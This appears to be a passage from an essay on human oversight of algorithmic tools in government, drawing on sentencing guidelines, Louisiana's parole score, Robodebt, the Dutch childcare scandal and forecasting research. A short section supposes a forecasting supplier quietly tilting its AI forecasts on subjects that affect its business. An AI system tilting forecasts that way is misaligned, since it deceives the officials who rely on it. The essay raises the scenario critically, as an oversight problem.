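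The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. In June 2026 the law firm Noerr reported that talks on the wider data protection package had made no decisive progress.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules for how people should supervise "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and systems that assist judges. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists software that drafts judgments as an example.

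*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output and stop it. The system must also enable them to ignore or reverse its output in any particular case and to "remain aware" of automation bias. A supplier could meet much of this with a clear screen, a manual and an override button. The article does not specify how many of the system's mistakes people must catch.

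*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's emphasis on suppliers, arguing that the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, for example, but the agency decides how long a caseworker has for each file. The Act does partly address the workplace, because it separately requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority.

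Agencies now have more time to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include most benefits and court software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

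Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act would usually cover a forecast of inflation or a coup. Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses consists mostly of those that affect particular people, and the Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. A foreign ministry that adopts an AI forecaster will therefore have to decide for itself who answers for the result.

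### The federal sentencing table

Legislatures can also order professionals to follow a tool rather than just consider it. In 1984 the US Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for federal judges, partly because similar offenders were getting very different sentences. The guidelines took effect in 1987. A judge added up points for the seriousness of the crime and for the defendant's record, then looked up the sentencing range, in months, in a table with 43 rows and six columns. The points for past crimes were based partly on a score that the federal parole board had used to predict reoffending. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances.

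About 200 judges ruled the system unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld it in 1989. Some judges later resigned in protest, and a few senior judges refused to hear drug cases. Judges mainly objected that the table prevented them from fitting the punishment to the person. It also moved power to prosecutors, who chose the charges and so strongly influenced which row applied.

The guidelines made sentences more consistent, though by less than one might expect given how much discretion they took from judges. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that the expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% to 11%.

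The federal sentencing guidelines stopped being binding in 2005 because of the right to a jury trial. In *United States v. Booker*, the jury's findings supported a range of 210 to 262 months in prison. The judge then found that Freddie Booker had possessed more crack cocaine than the jury had considered and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to between 360 months and life. The Supreme Court held that a judge's findings could not raise a mandatory range in this way. It could have required juries to find the extra facts, but a different majority of the justices chose to make the guidelines advisory.

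Judges gave about 70% of defendants a sentence within the guideline range shortly before *Booker*, about 60% in the following years and fewer than half by 2014. Prosecutors had asked for many of the sentences below it. The legal scholar and economist Crystal Yang found that differences between judges roughly doubled after the guidelines became advisory and appeal courts began to defer more to trial judges. As in Kentucky and Virginia, professionals followed a tool less often once they could depart from it. The decline may have been slower because federal judges still had to calculate the range correctly and explain any departure from it.

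### Louisiana's parole law

Louisiana went further by letting a risk score prevent a parole hearing. Its corrections department and Louisiana State University had used a $1.75 million federal grant to develop TIGER, a tool for identifying prisoners who needed services such as job training or addiction counselling. Officials began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018. At first, prisoners needed a low score, among other conditions, to be granted parole by majority vote. Those who did not meet the conditions could still be released by a unanimous vote.

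The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) required a low-risk rating for parole. The legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) lists the other conditions, which include a unanimous vote and three years without a major disciplinary offence. The law took effect on 1 August 2024. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after that date, so the rating matters mainly for people who were already in prison.

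According to an April 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, about 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the total, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old man who uses a wheelchair, had taken the classes the board wanted and had a clean disciplinary record, but officials cancelled his hearing because his score was moderate. Most of TIGER's factors are facts about the past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, and none measures what a prisoner has done to change while in prison.

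Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record in 2021, when the board still had discretion. A prison warden spoke in Allen's favour, and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously for release. Nearly four years later, Allen was working as a truck driver and had not violated parole. The hearing brought out information that the score could not, and there is no longer a way to use such information for a prisoner with a moderate rating. Allen's success alone does not show that the board was generally better than TIGER at choosing whom to release.

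The bill's sponsor, Patrick McMath, argued that unrealistic applications were taking up time the board needed for more deserving prisoners. But the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. A former board member, Keith Jones, objected to a score that took away the board's authority and asked, "Why have a parole board?" He and two other former members did not mind TIGER as one factor among many, but they objected to the board losing the power to decide.

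Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* reports that the parole board released 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office and 185 in the next two. ProPublica counted 1,785 hearings in the first period and 714 in the second.

| | Two years before Landry | Two years under Landry |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
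| Paroled as a share of hearings | 48% | 26% |

If the board had still paroled 48% of the people it heard, it would have released about 343 people under Landry, but it released 185. The unanimous vote and Landry's five new appointees to the seven-member board are more likely causes of that gap than prisoners being unable to get a hearing. The score cannot explain all of the fall in hearings, because the disciplinary rule also became stricter and the law took effect several months into Landry's term.

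Any harm to public safety is harder to measure. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole says in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that about 23% of the people it paroled returned to custody over five years, compared with nearly twice that share of everyone released. The board credits its careful reviews and supervision. Some of the difference must come from choosing safer people to parole. But a five-year record mostly reflects releases from before 2024, when the board could still overrule TIGER, so it is weak support for taking that power away.

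Some prisoners whom the score bars from parole will still leave prison early, because state law releases them without a board decision once they have earned enough credit for good behaviour. The law can therefore deny a hearing to a moderate-risk prisoner who might have convinced the board, then release the same prisoner later whether or not the board would have agreed. The board has started reviewing these prisoners' files to see whether they need special supervision.

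*Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. Most of the increase would presumably come from abolishing parole for new crimes, since the number of prisoners whose crimes predate that change shrinks each year. Legal scholars told ProPublica that the rule on scores may be unconstitutional because it could amount to increasing a punishment after the crime.

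A board left to make the decision may still use a score poorly. *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes* (Holmes, 2026) reports an American Civil Liberties Union analysis of Alabama's parole hearings. A low-risk rating made little difference, while opposition at the hearing sharply reduced a prisoner's chances. Louisiana could have kept Alexander's hearing and required its board to explain any departure from the score, which would have discouraged such neglect.

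### Ministers who gave up their own forecasts

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a rare case of politicians binding themselves to someone else's forecasts. Chancellors used to publish Treasury forecasts of growth and borrowing, and had an incentive to adjust them when a budget did not add up. In 2010 Chancellor George Osborne gave the job to the OBR, a new body led by three independent experts, and Parliament established it in law the following year. The OBR uses economic models, but its experts can adjust the results.

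The government normally adopts the OBR's forecasts as its own. It can disagree, but must explain why to Parliament. Ministers still choose taxes, spending and the fiscal rules against which the OBR judges them. Most of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees wanted a similar arrangement for crowd forecasts in intelligence reports. The OBR arrangement also fits Porter's theory well, since ministers gave up control of forecasting because outsiders had stopped trusting them with it.

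In September 2022, Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Government borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England had to step in to calm the bond market, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. The missing forecast was only one cause, as investors also disliked the tax cuts and some pension funds had borrowed heavily. But the episode made bypassing the forecaster look risky, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to ensure that the OBR assesses any similarly large package.

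Binding ministers to a forecast can make them react too strongly to small changes in it. In March 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that Chancellor Rachel Reeves would miss a borrowing target by £4.1 billion in 2029–30. Reeves announced measures, including welfare cuts made largely to meet the target, that turned the shortfall into a margin of £9.9 billion. The OBR put the chance of meeting the target with that margin at 54%. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance without the measures was about 48%, so they raised it by only about six percentage points.

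A ministry could copy the requirement to publish a forecast and explain any disagreement with it, but leave out the pass-or-fail target, which makes a tiny revision look like a crisis. Ministers would still have to answer for ignoring a forecast, because they would have to explain why they disagreed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed staff from checks they had previously done. From 2015, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Its software compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported with their annual income from tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply better evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

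This makes no sense for irregular work. Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits and truthfully report earning nothing. The software spreads the $26,000 evenly over the year, assigns $1,000 to each fortnight on benefits, and calculates a debt that the person does not owe.

Before Robodebt, staff sometimes used averages, but they also contacted employers to find out what people had earned. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find their own payslips, sometimes several years old. The government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before conceding in court in 2019 that an average alone could not prove a debt. In 2023 a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

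A better algorithm would not have solved the legal problem, because fortnightly earnings cannot be worked out from annual income alone. A person doing the calculation by hand would have made the same mistake, but the software repeated it hundreds of thousands of times at very little cost. Managers chose the method, made recipients disprove the results and kept going after lawyers had objected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

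The Dutch tax authority was at fault both for its software and for the penalties that followed. From 2013 it used a risk model to pick out childcare benefit claims for staff to check. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority later found the use of this factor discriminatory. Officials who received a high-scoring file did not learn why the score was high, so they could not easily notice that nationality had contributed.

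The size of the penalty was a separate problem. Parents had to pay a share of their childcare costs, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of it, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole benefit. A family that received €10,000 and fell €100 short on its own share could owe €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Even an unbiased and perfectly accurate model would not have protected that family from the debt, because the family really had made an error.

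Some of the worst cases began with human decisions rather than a model. In one, in the Netherlands, a team of investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped benefits for about 300 of its families. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

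In both countries, people whose job was to know the law or the cases raised objections years before the schemes ended.

| Who warned | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in Australia's social services department | 2014 | The proposal reached the cabinet without saying that the law would have to change |
| Colleen Taylor, an Australian compliance officer | 2017 | Taylor wrote to the head of the department, and the scheme continued |
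| Terry Carney, a member of an Australian appeals tribunal | 2017 | The department did not challenge Carney's rulings against averaging, and kept averaging |
| Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority | 2017 | Managers set aside Palmen's advice to compensate families |
| The Dutch national ombudsman | 2017 | Most of the families in the report waited years for compensation |

Taylor and Palmen described specific errors, and anyone could have checked whether they were right. A manager would have been wrong to count their objections as staff resistance to technology. The Australian department's decision not to appeal against Carney's rulings was especially damaging, because a loss in a higher court would have forced it to change the scheme for everyone.

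### The school strike in Minab

In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The US military was using Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

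The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside it can say how much the software, the data or the approval process was at fault. Even if Amodei's answer is correct, it could leave the most important question open. If an officer approved the target, investigators would need to know how long the officer had to decide and whether anything on the screen showed that the building was a school.

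### Green, Elish and the person who signs

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on officials being able to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and that research mostly shows they cannot. People follow wrong advice, reject correct advice and sometimes add biases of their own.

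Green also argues that these policies make matters worse by reassuring people. An agency that buys a flawed tool and the supplier that sells it can both defend it by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official appears to have failed at a task that was never realistic.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame, protecting the system and those who built it. One of its examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control-room light went out when the signal to close a valve was sent, so operators thought the valve had closed when it was actually stuck open. Early accounts stressed the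 operators' mistakes more than the misleading light.

A benefits officer with five minutes per file and no explanation of the score could easily end up in the same position. Officials who expect to answer for a tool's errors without any real chance of catching them have a sensible reason to resist it, even if it is accurate.

The Australian and Dutch scandals only partly fit Elish's account, because blame eventually reached ministers and department heads. The Dutch cabinet resigned, and an Australian investigation found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct. But this took years and required inquiries that could demand internal documents. Until then, the blame fell mostly on benefit recipients, who had to prove that they owed nothing.

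The best evidence against Green's first argument comes from the Allegheny County hotline, where screeners were less likely to follow faulty scores. Oversight can work when officials have information that the score lacks, and Green's case is strongest where they have only the information used to produce the score. Human review also has purposes besides catching errors. Allen's hearing gave a prisoner the chance to respond to the score in person, which would have been valuable even if the board had refused parole. Neither catching errors nor giving people a chance to respond justifies a review in which the official has no time to listen.

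Green proposes that agencies show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the task and that the planned human oversight works, and then submit the evidence to public review. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the human. Robodebt is a difficult case for this proposal because Australia already had government lawyers, a tribunal, an ombudsman and a cabinet process, and the scheme continued for four years despite these checks. Officials who hid legal advice from ministers might also have produced a misleading study of oversight. Public review would at least have given outsiders a chance to notice that the government had no legal basis for averaging.

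An agency could test oversight by adding a few deliberately wrong scores to caseworkers' files and counting how many the caseworkers catch, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The agency would have to correct each planted error before it affected anyone. If caseworkers caught only 3 of 20, the agency could no longer claim that human review made the tool safe. It would have to give caseworkers more time or better information, or stop holding them responsible for the errors they missed.

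## How reliance changes as the systems improve

As an AI tool improves, officials who check its output find fewer mistakes, so each check seems less worthwhile. Their own estimates also deserve less weight relative to the tool's. Officials should therefore rely more on the tool, but they may do so too slowly, or they may stop looking for errors while some remain that only they could catch.

### The best weight on a machine's forecast

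Take again two unbiased forecasts of next winter's asylum claims, one from an analyst and one from a machine. Call the analyst's typical error h, the machine's m, and the correlation between their errors r. If the ministry puts a weight of w on the machine's forecast and 1 − w on the analyst's, the blend has an expected squared error of

w²m² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

The last term is there because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The expression is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which gives

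w = (h² − rhm) ÷ (h² + m² − 2rhm)

In the table, the analyst's typical error stays at 2 (say, 2,000 claims) and the correlation at 0.5, while the machine improves. The last column is for a ministry that always averages the two forecasts.

| Machine's error | Best weight on the machine | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
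| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

When the analyst and the machine are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts cuts the error by 13%. By the last row, the analyst is as accurate as before, but the analyst's forecast adds nothing on average to the machine's. A ministry that still gives the two forecasts equal weight has an error 32% larger than if it had used the machine's alone.

The analyst stops adding anything once m falls to r × h, so the analyst's value depends heavily on how similar the two sets of errors are. If the machine has an error of 1, an analyst with an error of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8 improves on it by less than 1%, while an analyst with an error of 2 and no correlation improves on it by 11%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasters, likewise concludes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than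 a stronger but redundant one.

These weights are averages, and private information can change the best weight in a particular case. If a confidential report cuts the analyst's error to 0.5 while the machine's stays at 1, the best weight on the machine is zero. The analyst should then ignore the machine on the day the report arrives and follow it for the rest of the month.

Bias changes the best weight too. If the machine in the last row also overestimates by 1 every time and nobody has noticed, its best weight falls from 1 to 0.75. Once someone notices, the ministry can subtract the bias and return the weight to 1. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older language models 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and found that they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A ministry that keeps records could correct a bias like that fairly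 easily.

Few ministries know how large their analysts' and models' errors are, or how closely those errors are correlated. The best AI forecasters are about as accurate as superforecasters, which would justify giving the AI about half the weight when its forecast is combined with a superforecaster's, and probably more when it is combined with an ordinary analyst's. Good Judgment argues for combining its superforecasters' predictions with AI. If the two were equally accurate, combining them would cut the error by 13% compared with using either alone if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, but by less than 3% if the correlation were 0.9.

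### How real teams of people and AI perform

With the right weight, a blend of a human forecast and an AI forecast is, on average, at least as accurate as the better of the two, but teams of people and AI are often less accurate than whichever is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results below are in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

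| Performance of people working with AI | Difference |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments kept the AI's accuracy and the screen layout the same across different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most governments say they want to use AI.

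If the same pattern holds over time, a team will go from beating both its members to doing worse than its AI at about the point where the AI overtakes the person. This is an inference from different experiments, and nobody followed one team while its AI improved. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to the team, because the researchers knew which had done better, and some of the winners will have scored higher partly by luck. An agency has to choose between the person and the AI in advance.

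*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the experiments predate the best language models and mostly tested simple classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, largely answer this with a new review of 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results cover the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

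An average can hide a few people who do much better. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming 2026) reports a pilot in which people used AI to help them forecast questions from the betting market Polymarket. Most either copied the model and matched its accuracy, or used it to confirm what they already thought and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with it and were at least as accurate as the market. An agency would need long records to identify these people, as with the bail judges who beat their risk score.

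### Attention to a tool that is usually right

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on automation, much of it from aviation. They concluded that people monitor a reliable machine poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This is true of experts and novices alike, and simple practice doesn't fix it. An official with one forecast to consider all week may therefore stay alert, but a caseworker using a reliable risk score on sixty files probably won't.

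Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that a better AI can make the final decisions worse. The argument starts with a recruiter who can accept an AI's advice or make the effort to check it. Suppose checking is worthwhile only if the advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a weak AI's advice has a 30% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks it and gets the right answer. If a stronger AI cuts that chance to 8%, the recruiter accepts the advice unchecked, and 8% of those decisions are wrong.

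Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from real people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Each recruiter had either no AI or one of three AI tools, and those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period, and combines the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each tool.

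| Tool | Tool's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Followed the tool | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

The difference in accuracy between recruiters with the weaker and stronger tools could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker tool did better, but the difference was only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this would replicate, and notes that the instructions praised the tools in different words as well as giving different accuracy figures. The evidence for a difference in time spent is much stronger. But recruiters with the stronger tool worked about as long as those with none, so it is more accurate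 to say that the weaker tool made people try harder than that the stronger one made them try less.

Collins also objects, more basically, that recruiters with the stronger tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had always accepted its answers. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes the effort always gets the right answer, but these recruiters got it 72% of the time when working alone. Even when told that a tool was right in over 99% of cases, they departed from its answer in 15%. Inattention would have improved their results, so an agency gains nothing by buying a less accurate tool to keep its staff attentive. Inattention is dangerous mainly where the person could have caught the error, as the Allegheny County screeners could because they had heard the caller.

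### Skill after a period of AI use

Officials who rely on a tool for years may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths in the bowel for the doctor during the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres had performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

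A fall of one fifth in three months would be alarming if AI caused it. But the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or season may explain part of the change.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The figures are the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

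| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The Norwegian trial is larger and better planned than the Polish study, but its margin of error is too wide to rule out a moderate loss of skill among experienced doctors. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

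Forecasting takes longer to learn than spotting growths because the outcomes arrive months later, so an analyst might not notice a decline in skill for years. Reliance could also reduce an analyst's value without any loss of skill. In the asylum example, suppose the machine's error is 1.5 and the analyst's is 2. If the analyst starts reading the machine's forecast before making one, the correlation between their errors might rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The best weight on the machine's forecast would then rise from 0.77 to 1, although neither has become more or less accurate.

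### When overriding becomes the risky choice

Officials who resist a new tool can usually defend themselves by pointing to normal practice, but only until using the tool becomes normal practice. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that when machines become clearly better than doctors at diagnosis, existing American malpractice law will require their use. They fear this would lead to diagnosis by machine alone, and propose changing the law so that doctors keep a meaningful role in diagnosis. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor has a duty to rely on AI only if the institution has endorsed it and the doctor can understand enough about it to make an informed judgement.

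If officials are blamed three times as much for following a tool when it is wrong as for overriding it when it is right, an official who wants to avoid blame would follow it only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. If that imbalance were reversed, the threshold would fall to 25%. The official could then go from resisting the tool to following it against their own judgement, even if the tool had not improved.

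*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how the public assigns blame. In the experiment, 2,000 American adults read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI tool had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same choice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a new American sample in 2023.

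| Year and dose given | The tool had recommended it | The tool had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| 2020, unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 2023, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| 2023, unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, survey respondents judged a doctor less harshly for giving five times the normal dose on an AI tool's advice than for giving the normal dose against it. Following the tool's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor chose. Tobia and colleagues predicted that this advantage would grow as AI became more common, but by 2023 it had shrunk to 0.42 points. The later survey worded its question differently, which may account for some of the fall, but the results don't support the idea that blame is steadily shifting onto doctors who reject the tool's advice.

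Real jurors also hear experts and argue with each other. People may judge officials differently from doctors. In similar experiments about a judge who freed a drunk driver, Americans did not blame the judge any less for following an algorithm's advice.

An agency can influence how people assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes mock jurors who judged a radiologist who, like the AI, had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. A ministry that publishes its AI forecaster's error rate would give critics the same context, and an analyst who overrode the forecaster could also cite it.

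### Errors that many agencies share

When every ministry employs its own analysts, their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose ten agencies each have a 10% chance of missing a coming recession, for unrelated reasons. On average, one agency misses it and the other nine can warn the rest. If all ten use one model with a 5% chance of missing it, the average number of misses falls from one to 0.5, but there is a 5% chance that every agency misses it. The shared model is better if each agency acts alone, but it may be much worse if agencies depend on each other for warnings.

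Buying models from different companies may do less to reduce shared errors than it seems. In Spiro's test, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise. The correlation somewhat overstates the problem. If two forecasters both correctly give a 70% chance to each of a series of events, their errors are perfectly correlated because the same outcomes surprise them both. The models were also old and lacked the search tools that AI forecasters use.

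Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but no more than the true outcomes could explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. Officials now have more reason to copy AI forecasts, because they have access to AI that is more accurate than most officials.

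### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can help make it come true. Suppose a finance ministry publishes its estimate of the chance that a troubled bank will fail, and some depositors withdraw their money in response. If the true chance is 10% plus 0.6 times the published figure, then publishing 10% makes the true chance 16%, and correcting the figure to 16% raises the true chance again, to almost 20%. The published figure matches the true chance only at 25%. Publishing that figure would earn the forecast a good score for accuracy, even though doing so would have more than doubled the chance of failure.

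A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose the chance of a coup is 60% if diplomats do nothing, and each percentage point in the forecast they read leads them to cut that risk by half a point. After a 60% forecast, they would cut the risk to 30%. After a 40% forecast, they would cut it only to 40%, which makes 40% the accurate forecast. A developer who trains an AI forecaster purely for accuracy on such questions would therefore be training it to give the less useful warning. The diplomats' ministry can avoid this by asking for the chance of a coup if it does nothing, but that is a conditional forecast, the kind AI has been worst at.

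### Control of the model

Harford points out that people often make predictions to shape the future, and cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz's remark that the surest way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A company that supplies forecasts to governments could shape the future without such force, by tilting its forecasts on a few subjects that affect its business, such as the likely results of a new tax on data centres.

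A small tilt in the forecasts would be hard to detect from outcomes. With a typical Brier score of 0.10, a ministry would need about 160 settled questions to distinguish a steady tilt of five percentage points from chance, which would take 16 years at ten questions a year. Comparing several companies' forecasts on the same question is quicker, because nobody has to wait for the outcome, but it would not show whose forecasts were tilted and would miss a tilt that suited all the companies.

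### The thinking that officials would skip

Officials who receive a finished probability also miss out on the work of producing it. Harford compares this to having a language model write an essay, because the person who typed the prompt never has to think the argument through. A good planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to consider what they would do if things went wrong, which may leave them better prepared even if their forecasts are poor. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation.

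This is a good reason for officials to keep making forecasts, but it does little to justify preferring those forecasts to the machine's. A minister's team can spend an afternoon making its own estimates and then use the machine's.

### What it costs to ignore a better forecast

The harm from ignoring a good forecast is harder to see than the harm from trusting a bad one. Robodebt harmed people and led to court cases and a Royal Commission, but there is no inquiry when shelters stand empty because a planner preferred a worse estimate.

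The cost can still be large. Suppose the ministry wants enough beds for asylum seekers in 95% of winters. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, it needs spare beds equal to about 1.64 times the typical error. With an analyst whose typical error is 2,000 people, the ministry needs 3,280 spare beds. With a machine whose typical error is 1,000, it needs half as many. If it stays with the analyst, it must either pay for 1,640 extra beds every year or accept more winters in which people have nowhere to sleep.

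For routine questions with many outcomes on record, the harm from not following the forecast probably outweighs the risks of shared errors and lost practice. An agency can reduce both risks and still use the forecast. The case for following a forecast is weaker for a possible war, because few outcomes are on record and a shared error could be catastrophic.

### Remedies

The easiest safeguard is for officials to write down their own estimate before they see the machine's. This keeps their errors more independent and gives the agency the records it needs to calculate h, m and r. The evidence that it reduces copying is fairly good. In one of Dietvorst's experiments, people who saw a model's prediction first ended up much closer to it than people who never saw it. Writing down an estimate first may also protect officials from blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that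 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who dismissed an AI's warning after reading a scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

People who have committed to an estimate tend to stick too closely to it. An agency could avoid this by using a formula to combine the official's estimate with the system's, and asking the official only whether some decisive fact is missing. It would have to update the formula's weights as the systems improve. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's gave worse results than using the model's alone.

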